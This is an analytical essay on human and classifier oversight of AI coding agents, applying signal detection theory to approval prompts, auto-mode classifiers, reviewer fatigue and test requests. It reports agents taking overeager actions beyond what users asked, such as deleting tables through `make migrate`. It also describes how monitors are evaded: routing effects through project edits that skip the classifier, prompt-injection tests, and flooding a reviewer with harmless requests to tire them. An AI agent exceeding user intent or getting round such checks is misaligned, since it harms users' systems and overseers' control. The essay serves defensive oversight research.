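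Five prompts a week are unlikely to tire anyone, and screening makes each one much more worth reading. With a d′ of 2, a $200 loss from a harmful approval and a $2 loss from a needless denial, reading a flagged request is worth about $35 more than approving it unread, compared with 6 cents more for an unscreened request.

If the person has the last word, the system stops a harmful request only when the classifier flags it and the person denies it. Let H2 and F2 be the shares of flagged harmful and flagged harmless requests that the person denies. For the whole system,

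H = H1 × H2 and F = F1 × F2

H cannot exceed H1, however careful the person is. At an H1 of 0.89, 11% of harmful requests go ahead without anyone seeing them, or about one every nine weeks for this developer.

H can also be far below H1. Anthropic's testers denied 137 of the 937 dangerous commands that the classifier blocked. If their decisions on those commands had been final, the combined system would have stopped 13% of the 1,053 dangerous commands, slightly less than the testers stopped alone. People who see only a few prompts, each with a warning, would probably do better, but the experiment didn't test that.

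To do well, reviewers have to become much more suspicious of the requests they see, which the classifier has flagged. A flag multiplies the odds of harm by H1/F1, or about 222, so the best threshold, β*, falls by the same factor. With an L/K of 100, β* drops from 10 to 0.045. An ideal reviewer with a d′ of 2 would deny a flagged request unless it looked clearly innocent, stopping over 99% of the harmful ones and 71% of the harmless ones.

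According to *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022), earlier research suggests that people who get a yes-or-no verdict from an automated aid shift their criterion in the direction it indicates, but by less than they should. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* says that people tend to disregard an imperfect aid even when its advice could help. Users could easily stop trusting a classifier that is wrong about four of every five requests it flags, even though it would still be very useful.

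The table shows what happens per 1,000 requests if the reviewer's evidence is independent of the classifier's. The loss includes 42 cents for each request the reviewer reads.

| Arrangement | Harmful requests stopped | Needless denials | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything unread | 0% | 0 | $200 |
| Person reads everything, no classifier | 44% | 16 | $560 |
| Classifier's refusals stand | 89% | 4 | $30 |
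| Person decides flagged requests, ideal cut-off | 89% | 3 | $31 |
| Person decides flagged requests, a quarter of the ideal shift | 62% | 0.3 | $78 |
| Person decides flagged requests, old cut-off | 39% | 0.1 | $124 |

At these stakes, even an ideal reviewer doesn't improve on letting the refusals stand. Preventing needless denials is worth slightly more than the time spent reading, but not enough to make up for the occasional harmful request the reviewer approves. A reviewer who keeps the old cut-off makes the loss four times as large by approving most of the harmful requests the classifier caught. Asking a person to confirm each refusal therefore protects more against needless blocks than against harm. It makes sense if a needless block does serious damage, for instance by ending a long job.

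### Where the two error rates come from

The hit rate of 0.89 and the false-alarm rate of 0.004 come from different tests. The hit rate comes from plainly dangerous commands that Anthropic planted in its testers' sessions. The false-alarm rate comes from Anthropic's March 2026 post, which reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from its employees' sessions. The classifier may have changed between the two tests, and nobody has published its false-alarm rate for the testers' sessions. Anthropic also doesn't make clear whether the 10,000 actions include file reads and project edits, which never reach the classifier. If they do, the false-alarm rate for the requests the classifier judges is higher than 0.4%.

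The March post describes a classifier that works in two passes. The first is a fast filter that gives a yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to err towards blocking. The second, slower pass reasons through whatever the filter flags and makes the final decision.

| | Harmless employee actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
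| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second pass removes about 95% of the false alarms but also clears about one in nine of the overeager actions that the filter had caught. The overeager actions are cases from employees' sessions in which an agent went further than the user wanted. Anthropic reports a miss rate of 17%, which it calls "the honest number", but it found only 52 of these actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

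Using 17% instead of 11% hardly changes the person's task, since about 17% of flagged requests would still be harmful. The false-alarm rate matters much more, as it did for Axelsson's intrusion alarms. If F1 were 4%, the developer would see 41 flagged requests a week, and only 2% of them would be harmful.

### When the person and the classifier share a blind spot

The table of arrangements assumes that the reviewer can tell harmful from harmless requests as well after screening as before. This is optimistic because the classifier removes the requests that look obviously harmless, and the harmless requests that remain tend to resemble harmful ones.

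In the extreme case, the classifier and the reviewer rely on the same evidence. Suppose both have a d′ of 2, the classifier flags everything above the midpoint between the two curves, and the reviewer keeps the stricter cut-off that catches 44% of harmful requests and denies 1.6% of harmless ones. Among flagged requests, this reviewer denies 52% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones. Those rates give a d′ of 1.3. The reviewer is as skilled as before, but the classifier has already removed the easy cases. The reviewer has far fewer requests to read, but the final decisions are no more accurate.

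People and classifiers probably both tend to miss harm hidden in the code that a command runs, as with `npm run analyze`. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build files and rebuilds a program. Depending on a settings file in the project, it can also delete the source code and its history.

To test how AI approvers cope with this, they built 102 dangerous tasks, each with a safe twin that had the same files, request and command but a harmless version of the tool that the command ran. An approver that read only the command let harm through in 44% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 52% of the safe twins. When it read the whole conversation, it let harm through in 18% of the dangerous tasks but blocked 62% of the safe twins, so it had mostly become more suspicious.

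The same approver did much better when it also received a report of what the command had done in a trial run inside an isolated container. With the report, it blocked the harmful command in 84% of the dangerous tasks and in 1% of the safe twins, which gives a d′ of about 3.3. No people took part in the experiment, but a person who reads only the command can't tell the twins apart either.

The classifier and the user are less likely to share other errors. In most of the misses Anthropic examined in March, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. It might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed set of code changes, as permission to overwrite the shared history. The user knows what the request meant and could catch the mistake. But users who see only flagged requests never see the ones the classifier wrongly approved, where their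 knowledge would help most.

The classifier and the person also see different information. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages before the classifier judges an action, so that they can't bias it toward approval. A person often sees the agent's explanation, which helps if it is accurate but is otherwise misleading. The classifier can look up facts that a hurried person may not check. In August, Anthropic said that the classifier now checks whether the destination of a `git push` is public or private.

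### Setting the classifier for the person behind it

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed this kind of partnership for factories, aircraft cockpits and power-plant control rooms. An automated monitor watches a process and raises an alarm, and a human operator then examines the data and confirms or rejects the alarm. Sorkin and Woods treated the monitor and the operator as partly correlated noisy channels, meaning that both make errors and some of the errors coincide.

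Designers usually choose the alarm threshold that gives the automated monitor the best balance of detections and false alarms. The analysis showed that this setting does not give the best results for the monitor and operator together, because the threshold also determines how many alarms the operator has to check. Their combined performance depends heavily on how the operator responds to the alarms a given threshold produces, so designers can gain a lot by considering the operator's workload when they set it.

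Suppose a person made the final decision on every request flagged by Anthropic's two-pass classifier. Per 1,000 requests, the fast filter alone would send them 86, of which 1.1% were harmful, while both passes together would send about five, of which 17% were harmful. Suppose also that the person would deny 90% of the harmful requests on the short list but only 60% of those on the long one, where harm is rarer and there is more to read. The system would stop 75% of all harmful requests with both passes and 56% with the filter alone, even though the filter alone misses fewer harmful requests. If the person denied 90% of the harmful requests on either list, the filter alone would do better, stopping 84%.

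### A simulated reviewer who tires

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) asked how many requests software should pass to a reviewer who gets worse with every request. The simulation used 125 agent actions, which Turan labelled by hand as safe, needing approval or needing to be blocked. Fixed rules scored the risk of clear cases, and a language model scored ambiguous ones from 0 to 100. Actions that scored above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer, and the rest ran automatically.

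After ℓ reviews, the reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer's hit rate is 100% for the first C reviews, where C is the reviewer's capacity. Each further review lowers the hit rate by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, the hit rate is 60% at the 45th review and reaches 20% at the 65th.

| Capacity, C | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | If the reviewer sees everything |
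|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Software that escalates too few requests lets dangerous actions run unseen, but escalating too many exhausts the reviewer before many of the dangerous ones arrive. In all three cases, sending the reviewer every request was worse than sending about two thirds to three quarters of them.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and says that the result follows from this assumption. Any reviewer who starts out perfect and deteriorates quickly will do better with fewer requests, provided that the software can pick out the less dangerous ones. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, denied only about 17% of dangerous commands early in their sessions, which is below the lowest rate Turan's reviewer falls to when exhausted.

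The best shares of 64% to 72% don't apply to ordinary work either, because Turan deliberately chose hard cases and 83 of the 125 actions counted as dangerous. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, a useful classifier can safely let far more than a third of requests skip human review.

The labels are also open to dispute. Turan had a language model label the same actions in the roles of a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer. Fleiss' kappa for agreement among the three roles was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The model labeled 87 of the actions safe in the pragmatic role but only 45 in the cautious role. The majority label matched Turan's own 74% of the time. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these three roles.

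Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. With a reviewer capacity of 25 and software that escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When the software escalated only 26%, the attacker needed about 100 before the reviewer began to tire. By the same arithmetic, the attacker would need more than 6,000 if a classifier had a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. A clever attacker would instead choose harmless requests that look suspicious, because those reach the reviewer.

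### How the products use screening

Anthropic calls its screening system auto mode. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. Edits inside the project folder do too, because the user can review and reverse them later. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands and web requests. The user's allow-rules apply first, but auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, such as one that allows every Python command.

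When auto mode refuses an action, it normally gives the agent the reason instead of asking the user to confirm the refusal. The agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user for permission. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the software brings in the user. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would need about 5,000 harmless actions to reach 20 refusals through false alarms alone. A needless refusal is far less disruptive than an interruption of the user's work, because it usually means only one more attempt by the agent.

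Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps on those plans the following week. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by mid-November interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started in auto mode. Sessions without a user interface and those set up to comply with American health-privacy law still started with manual approval.

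OpenAI's equivalent for Codex is Auto-review, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would have gone to the user under manual approval. A separate AI agent reviewed them instead and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

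On synthetic tests, Auto-review refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of the actions in three main categories of prompt injection. The prompt injection figure falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, though Trębacz and colleagues considered many of the additional misses too minor to block. If 1 in 1,000 of the escalated actions were harmful, fewer than one of the seven refusals would on average have stopped any harm. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that testers misled Auto-review into approving actions, and that it offers little protection against a model that hides its intentions behind harmless-looking requests.

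### Tests by outsiders

The least favourable results come from Ji and colleagues, who gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, scale or risk was not. The classifier judged 160 of the 253 actions that changed something. Of those, it missed 70.3% of the harmful actions and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. These rates give a d′ of about −0.06, so on these tasks the classifier was no better than chance at telling harmful actions from harmless ones.

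Counting the actions that never reached the classifier, auto mode missed 81% of harmful actions. More than a third of the state-changing actions were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows automatically. When the usual command wasn't available, agents often used such edits to achieve the same effect. The overall hit rate is the share of harmful actions that reach the classifier multiplied by the share of those that it catches, so a better classifier alone wouldn't prevent the misses that come from actions bypassing it.

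Ji and colleagues say their results don't contradict the 17% miss rate on employees' sessions, because the workload was so different. The tests do concentrate on the classifier's known weakness, which is deciding what the user has agreed to.

Wu and colleagues also tested auto mode on 682 programming tasks from SABER, a benchmark in which carrying out an ordinary request naively causes harm. Some harm occurred in 14.8% of the tasks with auto mode and in 19.7% with no approval. On their own 102 tasks with hidden harm, the shares were 62.7% with auto mode and 71.6% without approval. These runs used Anthropic's software with an OpenAI model as the classifier and a third company's model as the agent, so they test the design of auto mode more than the product Anthropic sells.

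Two firms worked with Anthropic on more hostile tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, it missed 7% of these attacks, down from 12%. Apollo had kept some of the attacks secret from Anthropic. The stronger classifier caught about half of the secret attacks that the earlier version had missed, so the improvement was not limited to the examples Anthropic had seen.

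Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. These results are weak evidence of how well Anthropic's classifier works, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the company's latest models even with all permission checks turned off. Auto-review had more attacks to stop, and it reduced the success rate against OpenAI's model from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since released a new version.

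### Harm in flagged sessions

The evidence closest to everyday use comes from flagged sessions that Anthropic examined in May and June 2026, using a language model to grade them for harm. The agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the manually approved ones. Manual approval also looked worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

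These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how often the safety systems flag harmless sessions. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flag 63 harmful ones in each. If they flag 1,000 manual sessions in total, the share with harm is 6.3%. If they flag 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, perhaps because longer sessions contain more that looks suspicious, the share is 2.4%. Auto mode would then look much safer, even though the amount of harm is the same in both modes.

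The bias could also run the other way. Anthropic says auto mode lets agents work for longer, and longer sessions give them more opportunities to do damage, so a comparison per action might favour auto mode even more. Auto mode was still optional in those months, so its users had chosen it and may have had different projects or habits from the people who approved actions manually. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

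To settle the question, Anthropic would have to assign the two modes at random and grade a random sample of all sessions, flagged or not. If harmful sessions are rare, that sample would have to be large.

Anthropic also cites Gusto, a payroll company, where about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a refusal by the classifier. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the classifier is "doing real work", but false alarms alone could produce that figure. If the classifier wrongly refused 0.4% of harmless actions, about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless actions would include at least one refusal.

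### Actions that should still go to a person

Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Under Singapore's governance framework for AI agents, organisations should require human approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions, for unusual agent behaviour, and wherever the user has set a boundary. This risk-tiered approval sends certain kinds of action to a person regardless of the classifier's output.

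This changes the formula for joint detection. If either the classifier or the person can stop an action, then

H = H1 + (1 − H1) × H2′

where H2′ is the share of the classifier's misses that the person denies. H can no longer fall below H1. If the classifier catches 89% and the person catches 44% of what it misses, the system stops 94%. If they have the same blind spots, H2′ will be lower.

The disadvantage is that the person reads requests that are almost certainly harmless. The classifier's approval lowers the chance that a request is harmful from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,000. With a d′ of 2 and the reading cost used so far, reading an approved request is worthwhile only if a harmful approval would cost more than about $7,200, compared with $800 without the classifier. It is therefore clearly worthwhile for a request to delete a company's customer records, but not for one to delete a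 scratch file. If 10 of a developer's 1,000 weekly requests concern live systems, reading those 10 takes two and a half minutes a week.

Sorting actions into tiers has the same problem with hidden effects. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, a user asked the agent to run `make migrate`, an ordinary command for updating a database. Auto mode allowed the command, which also deleted three tables. A rule that looks for dangerous command names would have allowed it too. A rule based on what the agent can access is safer, such as withholding the live database's password until a person approves.

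People can also lose the ability to make these decisions well. The more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise and the less prepared they are when they have to step in, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues apply this idea to agents, citing research on coding agents in which experienced developers lost touch with the code they were supposed to review and struggled to fix even simple problems. A reviewer who sees a few prompts a week will be less tired than one who sees a thousand, but may also know much less about what the agent has been doing.

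## Ways to improve the reviewer's detection

Some requests will still go to a person after screening, so it matters whether that person can get better at catching the harmful ones. A remedy can lower the reviewer's criterion or raise their sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate shows which has happened.

The ideal reviewer with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 catches 44% of harmful requests and denies 1.6% of harmless ones. Catching 76% by lowering the cut-off alone would mean denying 9.9% of harmless requests. If d′ rose to 3 instead, the reviewer could catch 80% and still deny only 1.6%. Higher sensitivity helps every reviewer, whereas a lower cut-off helps only those who were approving too freely.

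### Bursts of frequent targets

Most remedies that researchers have tried for rare targets act on the criterion. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a 2007 experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe's group had people search X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives. After 300 practice images, people searched 1,000 images without feedback, and 2% of these contained a weapon. The researchers interrupted this task with ten bursts of 40 images. Half the images in each burst contained a weapon, and people got feedback on their answers.

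With the bursts, people missed no more weapons in the 2% images than in the 50% images. They also made more false alarms, and d′ stayed about the same. Caruso and colleagues think people judged how common weapons were from the bursts, because only the bursts included feedback.

The bursts added 400 images to every 1,000. At that ratio, a developer with 200 approval prompts a day would have to read 80 more, which would take 20 minutes at 15 seconds each. The benefit also fades within a few dozen trials, according to Chen and Howe. A developer with 200 prompts a day would get through that many in an hour or two of work.

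Wolfe and colleagues later tested a burst of frequent weapons on newly trained airport screeners. The screeners searched five sets of bags, and only the fourth contained many weapons. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the screeners found weapons more reliably in that set, and that the improvement carried over to the fifth.

In this study and a similar one with cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cancer, the criterion became less conservative and d′ also rose. Chen and Howe suggest that a burst can raise d′ only in tasks where rarity had lowered it. The 2026 meta-analysis found no consistent effect of rarity on sensitivity, so this rise in d′ may be uncommon.

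### Artificial threats at airports

Airports already test baggage screeners during real work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes a system that adds stored X-ray images of bombs, guns or knives to the images of passengers' bags. Many countries require it. A screener who spots the threat learns immediately that it was artificial, and airports use the results to find screeners who miss too many of these threats.

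It is harder to establish whether the system helps screeners catch real weapons. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which detection was higher at airports that had adopted the system than at those that had not. Screeners also found the work more engaging. But the airports may have differed in other ways, and the performance data are classified, so outsiders can't check how false alarms changed.

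### Probe trials

Becker and colleagues tested the same idea in the laboratory. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, of which 10% contained a T. Some students also got 50 probe displays scattered among these, each containing a T that was circled in red after the student answered. The remaining students got a burst of 50 displays halfway through, half of them with a T. Both methods increased hits on the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

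The later experiments used two targets, a T and an O, each present in 10% of the ordinary displays. In the fourth experiment, with 81 students, the overall hit rate rose from 68.7% without probes to 74.4% with them. The gain depended on which target the probes contained.

| Target | Share of probes | Hits without probes | Hits with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequently probed | 80% | 70.5% | 78.9% |
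| Rarely probed | 20% | 66.9% | 69.9% |

The rise for the rarely probed target was small enough to be due to chance. In the second experiment, some students saw probes of only one target, which did not help them detect the other.

Becker and colleagues also tracked 32 students' eyes. The probes drew students' eyes first to items that resembled the frequently probed target, but didn't make students examine more items before answering "absent". Becker and colleagues conclude that probes improve the search itself rather than lower the criterion. That is plausible for letters, which are easy to recognise once seen. But false alarms were too rare to calculate d′, and a lower criterion could have produced the same rise in hits while raising false alarms only from 1% to about 1.5%.

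Half of the students in the fourth experiment got no feedback on the probes, but the probes still helped them find the target that was probed often. The probes therefore seem to work mainly by making that target appear more common. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, partly because students who miss a probe would otherwise never learn that it contained a target.

### Catch trials against double screening

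Chen and Howe found a less favourable result with a harder task. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles any disagreement. Chen and Howe compared this double screening with a protocol in which only one person searched each image at first. This protocol used the time saved for catch trials, which were extra images that always contained a target. The catch trials raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%, which takes about 71 catch trials for every 100 real images.

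Chen and Howe ran two experiments, each with 14 people searching images and 20 reviewing what the searchers had flagged. In the first, people looked for a faint T on a noisy background. Catch trials made them more willing to report a target and probably increased hits, but the evidence for a higher d′ was weak. In the second, the targets were blurred discs that resembled tumours. Hits probably rose again, but false alarms nearly tripled, to around 20%, and d′ was about the same under both protocols. They advised against a clinical trial.

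The two teams' results are compatible if the number of false alarms added by a lower criterion depends on how closely harmless items resemble the target. Few displays of Ls look as if they contain a T, so Becker and colleagues' students could become readier to report a T without making many mistakes. Tests might similarly help an approver notice a command that wipes a disk, but they would probably also lead the approver to needlessly deny many more `git push` commands to unfamiliar servers.

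### False feedback and motivation

Telling people they are missing too much also moves the criterion. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) reports five experiments in which 20 of 500 images (4%) contained a target. Each group had 20 people, none trained in reading mammograms.

| What the researchers did | Images | Misses | False alarms | What shifted |
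|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told people they missed about 40% of cancers, against 20% for most people | Mammograms | Fewer | More | Criterion |
| Told people they missed about 16.5% | Mammograms | No clear change | No clear change | Neither |
| Told people they made too many misses and too many false alarms | Mammograms | No clear change | More | Criterion |
| Had people sign a pledge to do their best | Letters | Fewer | No clear change | Sensitivity |
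| Had people sign the same pledge | Mammograms | No clear change | No clear change | Neither |
| Had people read that the research might help save lives | Mammograms | Fewer | No clear change | Criterion |

The false figure of 40% had the largest effect. It reduced misses by 1.6 standard deviations and increased false alarms by 1.3. It also led people to report less effort and motivation than those who got no feedback or good news. The attempt to reduce both errors at once failed because people made more false alarms and caught no more cancers.

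The passage about saving lives looks like the best of these remedies, because it reduced misses by about 0.9 standard deviations with no clear rise in false alarms. But each group had only 20 people, so a moderate rise could have gone unnoticed. People also read the passage just before a single session, whereas reviewers would soon start clicking past a similar message at the top of an approval prompt.

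A company that makes agents could alarm its users without lying, by telling them that paid testers approved 86% of planted dangerous commands. Kunar and colleagues tested only invented figures about a person's own performance, so their results don't show whether true figures about other people would work.

### Reward

The formula for β* predicts that paying people to find rare targets should make them demand less evidence before reporting one, because payment changes their stakes. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) tested payment in online experiments with about 36 people each. People looked for three possible targets under a time limit, with at most one present at a time. Correct answers earned points towards a £25 lottery.

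When the rarer targets earned more points, people found them faster and missed fewer of them than when all targets earned the same. Prevalence still affected performance more than reward did. Hadjipanayi and colleagues also describe earlier work in which higher rewards restored people's detection of rare targets, and two studies that contradicted it.

A bonus for denying harmful requests would have to come with a penalty for needless denials, or users could collect the bonus by denying everything. To score the denials, the employer would also have to insert test requests that it already knows to be harmful or harmless.

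### Test requests for a developer

A product could insert test requests among a developer's ordinary approval requests, as airports insert test images among baggage X-rays. Each test would show a harmful command that never runs, even if the developer approves it, as in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers. The developer would then get feedback on their answer.

The developer with 200 prompts a day gets 0.2 harmful requests a day on average. If the product adds n tests, the apparent base rate becomes

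(0.2 + n) / (200 + n)

Setting this to 2% gives an n of 3.9, or about four tests a day.

| Apparent base rate | Tests a day | Time to read them |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 1 minute |
| 10% | 22 | 5.5 minutes |
| 44%, as in Chen and Howe's experiments | 157 | 39 minutes |

Four tests a day cost about $8 a week in reading time. The larger expense is the time developers spend reading real requests in case one is a test. A developer who used to approve everything unread and now reads all 200 requests spends 50 minutes a day on them.

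The reviewer described earlier, who makes half of the ideal adjustment for rarity and none for the stakes, catches 23% of harmful requests and denies 0.3% of harmless ones. If the tests convinced this reviewer that 2% of requests were harmful, and the reviewer still made only half of the ideal adjustment, those rates would rise to an estimated 51% and 2.4%.

If a harmful approval costs $200 and a needless denial costs $2, that change saves about $13 a week, slightly more than the tests cost. If a harmful approval costs $2,000, the change saves about $510 a week. These figures assume that people respond to tests as they would to real harm, which no experiment with approval prompts has established.

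The tests would worsen the decisions of a reviewer who already uses the best cut-off. At an L/K of 100, an ideal reviewer who believed that 2% of requests were harmful would deny 26% of harmless ones, or about 52 a day. The hit rate would rise to 91%, but the total loss from misses and needless denials would almost quadruple, because real harmful requests would be as rare as before.

A bonus of $10 for each test denied would roughly double the developer's personal stake when a harmful approval costs $200. But it would cost up to $40 a day, as much as the average daily harm from approving everything.

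Tests may be more useful for measuring detection than for improving it. At 20 tests a week, the company would have 80 after four weeks, enough to estimate a reviewer's hit rate on tests to within about 11 percentage points. The reviewer's denial rate on ordinary requests approximates the false-alarm rate, so the company could calculate d′ and c and find out whether the reviewer is too permissive before trying to change anything. Plainly destructive tests would also show which reviewers aren't reading the requests.

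### When the reviewer recognises a test

Tests can still be useful when reviewers know they exist. Chen and Howe told people about the catch trials and their purpose, and the criterion still moved. But their catch trials looked exactly like real targets. If reviewers can tell which requests are tests, their responses to those tests are no longer evidence of how they handle other requests.

Suppose the reviewer in the example recognises nine tests out of ten and denies them all. Among the remaining requests, the apparent base rate is only 0.3%. The reviewer would then deny 93% of tests but catch only about 33% of real harmful requests, and the company would wrongly believe that its reviewers were excellent.

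Airport screeners can sometimes recognise a test from the image itself. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that visual artefacts and unrealistic situations could make the projected threats less effective. A reviewer could likewise recognise a test command if it named a folder that doesn't exist in the project or had nothing to do with the agent's current task. To avoid this, the software would have to write each test to fit the project and the current task, and avoid repeating any of them too often.

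A reviewer might also mistake a real harmful request for a test. This does no harm if reviewers deny tests, as they are supposed to. But a busy developer who knows that test commands are never executed may approve anything that looks like a test, including a real command to delete a database.

The tests would also have to cover many kinds of harm, since Becker and colleagues found no benefit for a target that never appeared in a probe. With ten kinds of harm and four tests a day, each kind would appear about twice a week. If most tests used `rm`, developers might learn to look for `rm` and still approve a harmful `npm run analyze`.

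### Showing what an action would do

Even a suspicious reviewer can't find evidence that isn't in the approval prompt. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tried to raise sensitivity by showing people more of the evidence. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and ask to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so only the file's history reveals the problem.

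Eighty unpaid volunteers were assigned to four interfaces, 20 to each. The plain prompt gave a short description of the action. The detailed prompt added the exact tool settings. A third interface added the user's original instructions and a chronological log of earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, for example that an attachment came from raw invoice rows. It left the volunteer to judge whether that broke the instructions.

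Each person decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for 960 decisions in total. People approved 55.0% of unsafe requests with the plain prompt and 24.2% with the statement of consequences. Approval of harmless requests also fell, from 91.7% to 85.8%. The d′ and c values below come from each group's pooled rates.

| Interface | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
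| Plain prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16.3 s |
| Detailed prompt | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23.4 s |
| Log in order of time | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 38.6 s |
| Statement of consequences | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33.2 s |

People got better at telling the two kinds of request apart and also became more willing to deny requests, which accounts for most of the extra hits. If d′ had risen from 1.26 to 1.77 while c stayed at 0.75, hits would have risen only from 45% to 55%, and false alarms would have fallen to 5%.

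The rise in d′ is also less certain than the shift in criterion. The 95% interval for the rise would be about 0 to 1.1 if all the decisions were independent, but each person made 12 of them, so the true uncertainty is greater.

Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the information. After adjustment, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the statement than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. People decided about five seconds faster with the statement. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, they approved as many unsafe requests with the statement as with the log (7 of 30 with each).

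Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, which may make every interface look more effective than it would if unsafe requests were rarer. People who see unsafe requests half the time have good reason to read a log carefully and little reason to lean towards approval. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, and recommend that future studies vary the violation rate.

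If the same d′ values held at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and an L/K of 100, an ideal reviewer would catch about 11% of harmful requests with the plain prompt and 34% with the statement. That improvement would save about $30 per 1,000 requests in misses and needless denials, while the extra 17 seconds per request would cost about $470. The fuller interface is therefore hard to justify for every prompt, but using it for ten requests a week that affect live systems would add less than three minutes of reading.

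The statement also has to be correct. The volunteers saw only correct statements, but in a real product the statements would come from software that tracks where each file's contents originated. In a separate test, this software detected 89% of 120 violations. When part of the record of the agent's steps was missing, it detected only 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps. A reviewer who relies on a confident but incomplete statement might do worse than one who has only the log, which Hossain and colleagues say should be tested next.

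They also let the software block actions without asking anyone. One agent then carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 runs instead of 52, and it completed 100 harmless runs instead of 104. Where the user's instructions are clear enough for software to check, blocking may protect better than a well-designed approval prompt. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people the cases where the software lacks evidence, with a note of what is missing.

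### A second reviewer

Two reviewers can be more sensitive than one if they make different mistakes. If either can stop a request, two independent reviewers who each catch 44% of harmful requests and deny 1.6% of harmless ones would together catch 69% and deny 3.1%. A single reviewer with a d′ of 2 who lowered the cut-off until they also denied 3.1% of harmless requests would catch only 55% of harmful ones.

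People who search the same images often make the same mistakes. Chen and Howe report that in the 2007 luggage research, when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. But a 2021 study by Kunar's group found that double reading reduced misses of rare cancers in mammograms. Kunar and colleagues cite the 2007 result as evidence for double reading, while Becker and colleagues cite it as evidence against the practice.

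Reviewers would be less likely to make the same mistakes if they looked for different things. Hadjipanayi and colleagues describe a study in which observers missed fewer rare targets when each searched for only one type than when one person searched for every type. For agent requests, one reviewer could check for leaks and another for destructive changes.

None of these studies used approval prompts. A second reviewer of such prompts would also know less than the developer about what the agent was supposed to do. Having a colleague read all 1,000 of a developer's weekly requests would cost about $420. Even if the two reviewers' mistakes were fully independent, this would be worthwhile only if a harmful approval cost more than about $1,800. Like the fuller interface, a second review suits a small number of dangerous requests.

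### Forced delays

A product could disable the approve button for a few seconds so that users have time to read. In simple searches, a delay can prevent the hasty key presses that Fleck and Mitroff suspected, but it does little in harder ones. Becker and colleagues list several remedies that failed to remove the low-prevalence effect, including a forced delay, showing only half of the items at a time, and using an eye tracker to point out the parts of a display that people hadn't looked at.

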